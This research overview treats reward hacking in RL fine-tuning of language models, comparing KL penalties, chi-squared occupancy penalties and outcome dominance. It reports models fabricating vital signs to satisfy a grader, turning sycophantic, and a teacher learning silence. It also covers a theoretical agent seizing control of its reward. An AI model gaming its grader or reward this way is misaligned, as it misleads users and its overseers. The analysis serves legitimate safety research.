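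The researchers tested the method on clinical notes. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote notes from transcripts of medical visits, and an 8-billion-parameter judge scored the notes for completeness. The judge rewarded recorded vital signs, including invented ones. In one visit the doctor said only that the vital signs looked completely normal, but the note listed a blood pressure of 120/80 and four other exact readings, and the judge gave it 18 out of 18 points. The researchers had eight notes graded and used another model to rewrite the judge's instructions based on the grades. They then trained the note writer against the new judge with direct preference optimization, which has built-in regularization toward the starting model. In the table below, quality ranges from 0 to 1, and fabrication means at least three invented vital signs.

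| Training updates | Fabrication, reference samples | Quality, reference samples | Fabrication, envelope samples | Quality, envelope samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 0.651 | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| 32 | 0.5% | 0.663 | 0.5% | 0.659 |
| 64 | 15.1% | 0.589 | 2.1% | 0.666 |
| 128 | 19.8% | 0.563 | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Training against a judge corrected on samples from the reference made fabrication twelve times as common, even though the completeness score rose from 0.830 to 0.875. Correcting the judge on envelope samples prevented this, but training still brought no real improvement in quality (0.658, compared with 0.651). There were only three training seeds, and one of them produced 26 of the 38 fabricating notes in the worst cell. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, supplied all the grades treated as ground truth, so no physician has confirmed the quality figures. Eight grades were enough here,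 far fewer than the theory would suggest, because a rewritten instruction applies to every similar note, not just the graded one.

In their second experiment, a 27-billion-parameter model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong belief, and it could give only the correct answer or the user's. Because only two answers were possible, the researchers could compute the exponential tilt exactly. The untrained model was wrong 3.1% of the time. Training it against a judge that rewarded agreement, at a penalty coefficient of 0.25 (their β = 4), raised the error rate to 37.7%. Grading 256 samples from the reference still left the error rate above 33%, while grading 256 envelope samples lowered it to 2.1%. Grading every answer at least once took about 450 samples from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the reference.

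When the proxy overrated all the bad responses equally, samples from the trial policy worked without reweighting. The simplest lesson for a developer is therefore to look at responses from a policy already trained on the proxy, to see what the proxy encourages before trusting it.

### Heavy tails

The overrated responses so far have had modest rewards, so a policy has had to give them fairly often to benefit. If the reward has no upper limit, a policy can benefit from responses it almost never gives. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the average proxy reward can then grow without limit while the KL divergence goes to zero. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

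The result requires a heavy-tailed reward, meaning that P(U > t) under the reference shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. To construct the policy, choose a number c and a high threshold t. Raise the total probability of responses with U > t to c/t, and keep all relative probabilities the same above the threshold and below it. These responses are worth more than t each, so they add at least about c to the average. For large t, the divergence is at most about

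(c/t) · ln( 1/P(U > t) ).

With a heavy tail, for every positive a, P(U > t) is larger than exp(−a·t) once t is large enough. The logarithm is then less than a·t, and the whole expression is less than a·c. Since a can be as small as we like, the divergence goes to zero as t grows, while the gain stays at c.

Suppose that P(U > t) = 1/t³ for t above 1, and that c = 10. A policy that exceeds 1,000 in 1% of its responses gains about 15 points on average at a divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that exceeds a million in one response out of 100,000 gains the same 15 points at a divergence of 0.0003 nats. With the light tail P(U > t) = exp(−t), the same construction has a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold, so raising the threshold does not reduce it.

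Kwa and colleagues extend the proof to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text, by showing how to build such a policy token by token. If V has a light tail, its average can't move far at such small divergences, so the policy earns an enormous proxy reward without becoming better or meaningfully worse than the reference.

The theorem also applies to the cost C = −V. If costs under the reference policy have the 1/t³ tail, their average is 1.5. A policy 0.0003 nats away can raise this average to about 16.5, and other choices of c and t can raise it to any level at any positive divergence. The exact worst-case formula for a KL limit gives no finite bound here, because E[exp(tC)] is infinite for every positive t. Financial losses and damage that spreads from one system to others could plausibly be heavy-tailed. Training would find such a policy only if the proxy rewarded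 the same disastrous responses.

The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, the reward and the divergence are more likely to grow together. They are more worried about controllers that hold the KL divergence to a fixed target, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used. Once the average reward is large, a policy can get more reward within the same divergence by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it can give up quality elsewhere to do so. To test this, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a KL target of 0.5 and an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". The model filled its text with the word, and its proxy reward passed a billion. They note that clipping the reward, a common practice, would have prevented this.

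Real reward models seem to produce scores with lighter tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with two of them, a small model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia scores and the scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Starling's scores for the random sequences were ambiguous.

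Since random samples rarely reach the far tail, they also searched directly for sequences with high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. The paper gives the resulting gain in average reward as 0.0257, but its expression, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), equals 0.019. Adding the two numbers gives 0.0257, so the second may be missing a minus sign. Either gain is negligible for that much divergence. This is fairly good evidence that these two reward models can't be exploited through heavy tails, though both are small and old, and a stronger search might have found higher scores.

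### What a bounded reward fixes

A developer can rule out catastrophic Goodhart by bounding the reward. If U stays within a range of width R, the exponential tilt can't make any response more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Because of this density-ratio cap, the average of any non-negative harm can rise by at most the same factor, even if that harm has a heavy tail. The drawback is that a bounded reward can miss real differences between extreme outcomes. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent whose rewards stop at some limit has no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

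Bounding the reward leaves the other two problems. The supplement example already has a reward between 0 and 4 and only four possible outcomes. The cap of exp(4/β) is a useful guarantee at β = 5, where it is 2.2, but it is 55 at β = 1 and 2,981 at β = 0.5. A bounded reward can also favor the wrong outcomes. Clipping U at 2 would help in this example because the falsehood would then score no higher than an excellent answer, but the falsehood would still score higher than an ordinary answer.

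Kwa and colleagues also give a positive result for light tails. Let U = V + X, where X is the reward model's error. If V and X are both light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the average V under the optimal policy grows without limit as β goes to zero. X and V must also be independent, a condition that appears in their discussion but not in the formal statement. The last step of the printed proof assumes its conclusion, but a short alternative works if exp(V/β) and exp(X/β) have finite averages for every β. The optimal policy reweights the reference probabilities in proportion to exp(V/β)·exp(X/β). When X and V are independent under the reference, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so the policy's outcomes are the same as if the developer had trained on V itself.

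Independence is a strong condition because it requires the reward model to be no more likely to overrate a bad response than a good one among the reference policy's responses. In the supplement example, the error is 14 for the worst response and zero for all others, so it depends heavily on quality.

Harder selection can stop improving quality even when the reward model is right on average at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a normally distributed V with an error that averages zero at every value of V but varies only when V is between −1 and 1. If we keep only responses with very high U, nearly all of them come from this middle range, because a large positive error can produce such a score only there. The paper gives the limit of their average V as 0. It should be 1, since responses near the top of the range need a smaller error to reach the same score, but in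 either case harder selection soon stops raising average V.

### Measured overoptimization

Overoptimization occurs when further training on the proxy lowers the true value. The standard measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2023), which used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxies on its preferences. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the gold reward in the 2023 experiments first rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. Because the reward models they tested had light tails, Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and value explains the decline.

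Aouad and colleagues asked how much divergence a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and the developer sees M comparisons between pairs of them. For any policy within K nats of the reference, the average gain is at most

σ · √( 2·min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The K part is the familiar square-root bound on the average. The other part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. The best of n normal draws is only about σ√(2·ln n) above the mean. Data therefore helps very slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by 37%. The formula also suggests allowing about 2.3 more nats for each tenfold increase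 in data.

A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold rewards, and Qwen models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters served as proxies. Aouad and colleagues sampled 8,192 responses from the reference for each of 128 test prompts, then selected the response with the highest proxy reward from groups of up to 8,192, a KL divergence of about 8 nats. They also tried exponential tilting on the same responses. For each amount of data M, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any strength of optimization. With the smallest proxy and noiseless preferences, the predicted growth with √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for linear growth. When the preferences were noisy, ln M fit slightly better than the predicted form, so the data support slow growth more firmly than they support the exact formula.

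The theory explains why the gain levels off, but not why it reverses. Its proofs use an ideal proxy that assigns each response its expected true reward given the comparisons. More optimization against such a proxy can't lower the expected true reward. The decline must therefore come from proxies that assign higher rewards than their data supports, as the reward model in the supplement example does when it scores the falsehood.

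Stopping training at the peak of these curves, a common response, does not ensure outcome dominance. In the supplement example, the average V peaks at 1.013 when β is about 1.35 and the divergence is 0.09 nats, and it falls below the reference's average at about 0.28 nats. At the peak, falsehoods are nine times as common as under the reference, so a developer who measured the true average perfectly and stopped there would still release a policy that fails outcome dominance.

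## Closeness in actions over long tasks and to imperfect reference models

Unlike the single-action responses in the examples so far, a long answer or a task that uses tools involves thousands of small choices. The average divergence per choice can be low even when a change in the model's behavior decides the outcome. The reference can also be a poor policy to stay close to, because it usually learned by imitating people and may do things those people never would.

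### Adding up the divergence over an episode

Suppose a policy acts in a sequence of states s₁, s₂ and so on, where each state includes everything that has happened so far. The probability of a whole episode is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's probabilities for what happens next. The environment's factors are the same for both policies, so they cancel in the ratio of the two episode probabilities. Taking the logarithm and averaging over the episodes that π produces gives

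KL(episode) = E_π[ Σₜ KL( π(·|sₜ) ‖ π0(·|sₜ) ) ].

By the chain rule, the divergence over an episode is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, in the states that π itself reaches. For a written response, each step is a token. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) uses this rule to measure how far a student model is from the teacher it imitates.

The earlier bounds on events and averages apply to this total, so a per-token limit becomes weaker as the text gets longer. A limit of 0.01 nats per token allows 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, which is enough for a policy to show in every response any behavior that the reference shows in at least one out of 22,026.

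In the supplement example, suppose the answer has 1,000 tokens and one token decides whether it calls a dangerous combination safe. The reference picks the wrong token once in 1,000 answers. A policy that always picks the wrong token but otherwise matches the reference has a divergence of ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, which averages 0.007 nats per token. Sabbaghi and colleagues saw helpfulness collapse at around 0.3 nats per token, more than 40 times as much, so a developer who watched only the per-token average would see nothing unusual.

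The average can also be high when outcomes haven't changed. Suppose an answer has ten sentences, and the reference chooses each from 1,000 equally likely phrasings with the same meaning. A policy that always uses the same phrasing for each sentence has a divergence of 69 nats from the reference. If the answer is 200 tokens long, that is 0.35 nats per token, even though the outcome distribution is the same. The total is also misleading, because it is ten times the total for the dangerous answer.

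### Where reinforcement learning changes the tokens

Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems concentrates its changes in a few tokens. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with two versions trained on problems with checkable answers. One was a SimpleRL model trained with GRPO. The other was trained with DAPO, which allows larger updates and has no KL penalty. At every position in the trained models' solutions to AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the team compared the base and trained models' next-token probabilities. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that can't exceed ln 2.

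The divergence between the trained and base models was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions. Even where the distributions clearly differed, the trained model's top choice was among the base model's three most likely tokens more than 90% of the time for SimpleRL and more than 80% for DAPO.

To find out whether these few positions mattered, the team let one model write and swapped in the other model's token only where the two diverged strongly:

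| Model writing | Tokens from | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Changing about 38 tokens tripled the base model's accuracy, and changing 29 undid the gain. The base model's tokens mostly looked reasonable in context, but they made the rest of the solution worse. These measurements don't convert directly into nats of KL divergence, and the training improved the results in this case. Still, the measurements make it plausible that an equally sparse change could do serious harm.

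### Measuring where a policy ends up

In tasks with many steps, the effects of small changes in action can also accumulate in the environment. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a simulator of insulin treatment for diabetes, where the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference in its actions, but the patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. The researchers therefore propose comparing occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there over an episode.

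They define reward hacking by comparing a policy's average true reward with the reference's, as He and colleagues do. The definition applies to reasonable proxies, which have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions the reference visits. In a traffic simulator, for instance, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. A policy trained to increase speed used self-driving cars to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved faster while the cars on the ramps stood still.

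Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalizing the average divergence between action distributions can't guarantee an improvement in true reward, whether the penalty uses KL divergence or any other measure from the same broad family. A simplified version of their construction has a good state and a bad state. At each step, the task ends with a small probability p. The reference policy moves permanently from the good state to the bad one with probability p, and the new policy does so with probability 2p. The reference spends about half its time in the good state, and the new policy only a third. The proxy wrongly gives the bad state a higher reward, but it agrees with the true reward in enough other states to remain correlated with it. As p shrinks, the two action distributions become almost identical and the average penalty goes to zero, but the loss in true reward stays the same.

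This change would still count toward a fixed limit on the episode's total divergence, because it adds about 0.13 nats however small p is. The usual penalty would not prevent it if the proxy gives a reward at every step, because the gain in reward grows with the length of the task while the divergence stays at about 0.13 nats.

The KL divergence between occupancy measures is never larger than the total KL divergence over the episode, by the data-processing inequality. It can be much smaller, because it ignores differences between routes that lead to the same states. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the two are equal for a chatbot that writes a single response, because the state is then all the text so far and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. They generally differ once a model uses tools or talks with a user, since the environment can then respond in different ways.

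### Why chi-squared divergence replaces KL

Laidlaw and colleagues also replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, the average under π of μ_π/μ_π0 − 1, where μ is the occupancy measure. When a state is 1,000 times as common under π as under π0, each visit adds ln(1,000), or about 6.9, to the KL average and 999 to the chi-squared average.

Chi-squared divergence also gives a direct guarantee. With σ_U and σ_V as the standard deviations of the proxy and true rewards under the reference,

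(E_π[V] − E_π0[V])/σ_V ≥ (1/r)·( (E_π[U] − E_π0[U])/σ_U − √((1−r²)·χ²) ).

To prove it, we rescale both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference, and call them U′ and V′. The difference U′ − rV′ has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from π0 to π can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The average of U′ − rV′ under π is therefore at most √((1−r²)·χ²), and rearranging gives the result. This suggests training with a penalty of σ_U·√(1−r²) times √χ², which is smaller when the proxy is better.

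Occupancy measures have no simple formula in most environments, so the researchers trained a second network to tell the two policies' states and actions apart and estimated the ratio of the occupancy measures from its output. They tested several penalties in five environments. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty coefficient for each method. The occupancy columns cover both states and actions.

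| Environment | Reference | No penalty | Action KL | Occupancy KL | Occupancy χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as action KL | 16.94 |

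Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In the glucose and pandemic simulators, the penalty on actions left the policy about as good as it started, while occupancy penalties improved it. The advantage of chi-squared over KL is less consistent. In RLHF, the gap is smaller than the variation between runs, and in the pandemic simulator, KL did better than chi-squared when the penalties compared only states (−10.24 versus −10.68). The researchers also chose the best coefficients using the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have. But their plots suggest that occupancy and chi-squared penalties work over a wider range of coefficients, so a developer might not need to choose as precisely.

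Kwa and colleagues reply that KL divergence has the same weakness against heavy-tailed rewards when it compares occupancy measures. Chi-squared divergence removes this weakness if the reward has finite variance. In the earlier example with a tail of 1/t³, a policy gained 15 points at a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. The reward's variance in that example is 0.75, so by Cauchy–Schwarz any policy that gains 15 points must have a chi-squared divergence of at least 15²/0.75 = 300. If the tail is heavy enough to make the variance infinite, chi-squared divergence gives no protection either.

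Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build on this work by training against the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. If g is the gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations, their lower bound on the gain in true reward is

r·g − √(1−r²)·√(χ² − g²),

also in standard deviations. They report better worst-case returns than the earlier chi-squared method in five environments. The correlation in the supplement example is 0.73, and the two bounds give these results for the exponential tilt:

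| β | KL (nats) | χ² | Lowest average V, Laidlaw | Lowest average V, Liu | Actual average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.039 | 0.087 | 0.960 | 0.985 | 0.994 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.952 | 0.956 | 0.979 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 47.4 | −1.41 | −1.01 | −0.99 |

As β falls from 1 to 0.5, KL divergence rises about eightfold and chi-squared divergence more than seventyfold. Nearly all of the increase in each comes from the falsehood. At β = 2 and β = 1, both bounds show that the average is above the reference's 0.889, which no KL bound in the earlier sections could do.

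But the certificate depends on knowing r. A developer who estimates r from 500 graded answers sampled from the reference will probably see no falsehoods. The proxy then matches the grades perfectly, so the estimated correlation is exactly 1 and the formula gives a penalty of zero. Even with the right correlation, the bounds certify only the average, and the policy at β = 1 still doesn't dominate the reference.

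### When the reference is an imitation

All of these methods assume that staying near the reference is safe. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) question this for references that learned to predict what people would write. Such a reference, π0, is only a model of those people. The people themselves are the trusted policy, τ, at least in the sense that they would never do the particular thing we want to avoid.

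Suppose the pharmacists whose answers trained the supplement model never give the falsehood and otherwise answer exactly as the reference does. Then KL(τ‖π0) is ln(1/0.999), or 0.001 nats, so the reference is an excellent imitation by the usual measure. The fine-tuned policy at β = 1 is 0.18 nats from the reference, but its divergence from the pharmacists is infinite because it sometimes gives an answer they never give. KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so two small divergences don't bound the third. Training a predictor makes KL(τ‖π0) small, but that average gives no weight to anything the trusted people never do.

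The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues describes how a reward-seeking policy could use this gap. They assume an ideal imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that no computer can carry out exactly. It treats every computable model of the data as a hypothesis and halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its program.

Take any hypothesis about how people behave. A somewhat longer program describes people who behave in the same way until some event E occurs, and who from then on do whatever earns a high reward. If E has never happened, both programs have predicted the data equally well, so no amount of past data favors one over the other. If the second program is Δ bits longer, it keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. The same holds for every hypothesis, so after E the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the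 reward-seeking policy gives it. That policy is therefore within Δ·ln 2 nats of the imitator. (The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead, which gives a looser bound.)

The extra length Δ covers a description of E, a description of the reward, a number that sets the target for the search, and a constant for the search program. It doesn't depend on how long the policy then acts. If Δ were 100 bits, a policy could seek reward for the rest of its existence with a total KL divergence of at most 69 nats. More training data helps only by making it harder to find simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this effect grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

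The theorem doesn't establish whether high reward is bad. Cohen and colleagues argue separately that it is, because an agent could get the most reward by taking control of how people assign it. They don't conclude that another distance would work better than KL. With a limit on total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event), every action that becomes more likely is one that maximizes reward, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted people.

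### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral played both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, and they trained the teacher to make the student's replies as positive as possible, as scored by a small sentiment classifier. The reference was Mixtral without this training. Instead of penalizing divergence from the reference, they designed the policy so that its divergence over the whole 256-token episode could not exceed 10 or 20 nats.

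The teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5 out of 1, and silence leaves room for more replies in the episode. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Once the transcript contained a few empty turns, the reference also gave further empty turns a higher probability, so continuing added very little divergence. In comparisons of paired transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the untrained teacher over the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time and over the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time.

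A limit of 10 nats over 256 tokens is 0.04 nats per token. When the researchers lengthened the conversations but kept the total the same, the average per token fell, but empty turns stayed about as frequent in the 10-nat runs and became more frequent in the 20-nat runs. They therefore recommend that developers look at total divergence.

The evidence that imitation itself is to blame is weaker. At exactly 10 nats, the trained teacher would be as close to people as it is to Mixtral only if silence occurred in about one real conversation in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues find that frequency implausible, but they couldn't measure it. They also say the experiment doesn't test whether the best ways of earning reward tend to be simple. There were only seven training runs, and they discarded one of the 10-nat runs because it had learned too little.

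Today's models meet some of the theorem's assumptions. Developers still train base models to predict human text, which makes the divergence small in the wrong direction for this purpose, and these models give almost every continuation some probability. Agents that use tools face new situations, and a reward such as passing a set of software tests has a short description. But neural networks aren't ideal Bayesian predictors, and it's only a conjecture that they favor simple programs in a similar way. Unlike the Mixtral model in the experiment, the usual reference has also had further training on example answers, which could make behavior like the silent teacher's much rarer.

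Some methods limit only the change from one training update to the next. KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so many small updates can take a model arbitrarily far from the original. The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* is about how much modern training still relies on a trusted starting model.

### Repairing the reference

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. If the set contains the true model, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted people do. Every log ratio relative to the imitator is then at least as large as the one relative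 to the people, so any KL limit relative to the imitator also holds relative to the people. However, nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model, and Cohen and colleagues have no experiments with it.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objects that this approach works only until we want an AI to do something we couldn't do ourselves. Curing malaria, for example, might require many steps that no person would think of. Another commenter suggests applying the KL penalty at several scales, such as to the tokens and to a summary of the text. This would help with the ten rephrased sentences, because their summary wouldn't change, and it could expose the silent teacher, because its summary would look strange. But choosing what goes into the summary requires some judgment about what matters.

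Outcome dominance goes further by comparing only how good the results are. The ten rephrased sentences pass and the single dangerous token fails, however long the answer is. The silent teacher also fails if V measures how good the conversation is. But a policy that dominates the supplement model may still give the falsehood in up to 0.1% of answers, because that flawed reference does.

Dominance does carry over from the imitation to the trusted people better than KL divergence does. If π dominates π0, then for every threshold t,

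P(V ≤ t under π) ≤ P(V ≤ t under π0) ≤ P(V ≤ t under τ) + √(KL(τ‖π0)/2),

where the last step is Pinsker's inequality. The divergence on the right is the one that training a predictor makes small. For the pharmacists it is 0.001 nats, so a policy that dominates the reference is at most 2.2 percentage points more likely than they are to end at or below any level of quality. Over long tasks, though, the chain rule applies to the imitation as well. An error of 0.001 nats per token becomes 1 nat over 1,000 tokens, and the allowance grows to 71 percentage points, which is almost no guarantee.

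A developer can avoid this loss by using the trusted people directly as the benchmark. This is impractical for KL divergence because nobody knows the probabilities with which people choose their words. Comparing outcomes requires only graded examples of their work. Neither benchmark establishes how a policy will behave after an event that has never occurred, because there are no graded outcomes from such situations. A policy could match the pharmacists in every test and still behave differently from them when such an event happens.

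## What outcome dominance guarantees and what it leaves open

Every KL limit above zero allows outcomes to get somewhat worse, whereas outcome dominance rules this out at every level of quality. But dominance applies only to what V covers, and confirming it can take a very large number of graded outcomes.

### Equivalent forms of dominance

Write F(t) for the probability that π ends at or below t, and F0(t) for the same probability under π0. Dominance means that F(t) ≤ F0(t) for every t. Three other conditions are equivalent to it:

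- **Quantiles:** Let Q(u) be the lowest value t for which F(t) is at least u, so that Q(0.5) is the median. Then Q(u) ≥ Q0(u) for every u between 0 and 1.
- **Pairing:** We can pair the outcomes of the two policies, keeping each policy's probabilities, so that the new outcome is never the lower one in a pair.
- **Expected utility:** For every utility function that never decreases as V rises, expected utility is at least as high under π as under π0.

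Suppose F(t) ≤ F0(t) for every t, and let t = Q(u). Then F0(t) ≥ F(t) ≥ u, so Q0(u) ≤ t = Q(u), which is the quantile condition. For the pairing, draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and pair Q(u) with Q0(u). Q(u) ≤ t exactly when u ≤ F(t), which has probability F(t), so the new outcomes keep their distribution, and so do the reference's. If no pair gets worse, no pair loses utility, so expected utility can't fall. To recover the original condition, let utility be 1 for outcomes above t and 0 for the rest. Its average is 1 − F(t) for the new outcomes and 1 − F0(t) for the reference's, so if the average doesn't fall, F(t) ≤ F0(t).

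*An invitation to coupling and copulas* (Colonius, 2015) calls this construction quantile coupling. It credits the equivalence between dominance and pairing to a 1965 theorem by Strassen, which also covers outcomes that don't lie on a single scale. For ordinary numbers, quantile coupling is enough to prove the equivalence (*A monotone isomorphism theorem*, 2015).

In the earlier example with outcome values 0, 1 and 2, the reference had probabilities 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, and policy A had 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40. If we pair A's quantiles with the reference's, the outcomes are equal in 80% of pairs and A's is one point higher in the other 20%. Policy B, with probabilities 0.35, 0.10 and 0.55, is one point higher than the reference in 25% of pairs but one point lower in 5%, and every other way of pairing them also has some pairs where B is lower.

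The paired outcomes don't necessarily belong to the same user. Colonius warns that there is no principled way to match results observed under different conditions, and that the choice of coupling is somewhat arbitrary. Suppose half of all questions are about supplements and half about doses. The reference answers the supplement questions well and the dose questions badly, and the new policy does the opposite. The overall outcome distribution is the same, so the new policy passes the dominance test, although everyone who asks about supplements is worse off. A developer can require dominance separately for each kind of question, which implies dominance overall, but testing this takes enough graded answers of every kind.

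### What dominance rules out

Dominance holds for every increasing utility function, so it depends only on the order of the outcomes. Changing their values without changing their order can't reverse it, but it can reverse a ranking by averages. In the supplement example, the quantilizer with k = 10 gave 99% excellent answers and 1% pleasing falsehoods. If a falsehood is worth −10, the quantilizer averages 1.88 and the reference 0.889. Someone else might value a falsehood at −1,000, and then the quantilizer averages −8.02 and the reference −0.10. A policy that raises its average at the expense of a worse tail therefore doesn't dominate the reference.

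Setting t to the lowest possible value shows that the worst outcome can't become more likely. An intermediate outcome can become more likely if the extra probability comes from worse outcomes. In the supplement example, dominance still leaves a lot of room for improvement. A policy that gives excellent answers 99.9% of the time and the falsehood 0.1% of the time dominates the reference and has an average V of 1.988.

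The quantile condition also gives a guarantee for most of the usual risk measures. Chittepu and colleagues use spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of the cost quantiles in which higher costs never get less weight than lower ones. The plain average and CVaR are both examples. If π dominates π0, every cost quantile is at least as low under π as under π0, and therefore every spectral risk measure is too, so a developer doesn't have to decide in advance how risk-averse the users are.

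Second-order dominance, the weaker version for risk-averse people, requires the average shortfall below every threshold t to be no larger under π than under π0, counting outcomes above t as zero shortfall. Equivalently, expected utility must be at least as high under π as under π0 for every utility function that is increasing and concave, meaning that each further unit of V adds no more utility than the last. A supplement model that gave only ordinary answers would satisfy this condition, because it has a higher average than the reference and no bad outcomes. It would fail first-order dominance, because users would lose the 10% of answers that were excellent, and those who need one would have good reason to object.

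### When the grades are wrong

Suppose a grader scores responses from 0 to 2 and gives the top score to one response that the reference produces with probability one in a billion. A policy that always gives this response dominates the reference on measured value, since no score could be higher. Its KL divergence from the reference is ln(10⁹) = 20.7 nats. If the developer had checked the grader against experts on a million responses sampled from the reference, the sample would have had only a 0.1% chance of including this response.

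A KL penalty at β = 1 would rule this policy out, because its divergence would subtract 20.7 points while its score could rise by at most 2. A dominance requirement has no such penalty for unfamiliar behavior. In the supplement example, a developer who measured outcomes by U would accept a policy that always told the falsehood, because it would score 4 every time.

We can work out how much these errors matter. Let M be the measured value, and suppose that π dominates π0 on M. If the true value V is at or below t, then either M is also at or below t or the grader has overrated the response. Applying the same reasoning to the reference gives

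P(V ≤ t under π) ≤ P(V ≤ t under π0) + P(M > V under π) + P(M < V under π0).

The true outcomes can therefore violate dominance by at most the rate at which the grader overrates the new policy's responses plus the rate at which it underrates the reference's. Experts can estimate the underrating rate from reference samples. The overrating rate depends on the new policy, and a KL limit restricts how much it can grow. If the grader overrates 0.1% of the reference's responses, it can overrate at most 3.7% of the new policy's responses under a limit of 0.1 nats, but it could overrate all of them under a limit of 20.7 nats.

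In the one-response case, the developer could ask experts to examine that response. This is much harder if the policy gives a different unfamiliar answer to every prompt, or if its answers are too long or specialized for the experts to judge. Staying close to the reference keeps earlier checks of the grader informative.

### Outcomes outside the measurement

Dominance on one measure allows anything else to get worse. Chittepu and colleagues apply dominance only to harmfulness, and they note that pressure toward harmlessness can lead a model to refuse requests. A model that refused everything could do very well on the harmfulness measure, so their training objective also rewards helpfulness.

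The neglected outcome can also be a harm. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work on quantilizers, describes an agent that trades stocks for profit without regard for whether it crashes the market. If V is the agent's profit, its trades could dominate those of any human trader and still cause a crash. A KL limit gives at least a loose bound on effects that nobody thought to measure, but only on the kinds of prompts where the developer measured the divergence. A model trained on medical questions could lose programming skill under either requirement.

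Measuring several outcomes helps, but testing each one separately can miss how they combine. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers are both helpful and safe, and the other half are neither. The new policy gives helpful but unsafe answers half the time and safe but unhelpful answers the other half. Helpfulness and safety each have the same distribution as under the reference, so the new policy passes both tests, even though none of its answers is both helpful and safe.

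To catch this, we can count one answer as at least as good as another only if it is at least as good on every measure. This is a partial order, since it doesn't rank a helpful but unsafe answer against a safe but unhelpful one. *Interacting Particle Systems on Random Graphs* (2024) defines dominance for such orders. A set of outcomes is non-decreasing if, whenever it contains an outcome, it also contains every better one. The new policy dominates the reference policy if every non-decreasing set is at least as likely under the new policy. The answers that are both helpful and safe form such a set, and its probability has fallen from 50% to zero, so the new policy does not dominate. The pairing and expected-utility conditions remain equivalent to this definition.

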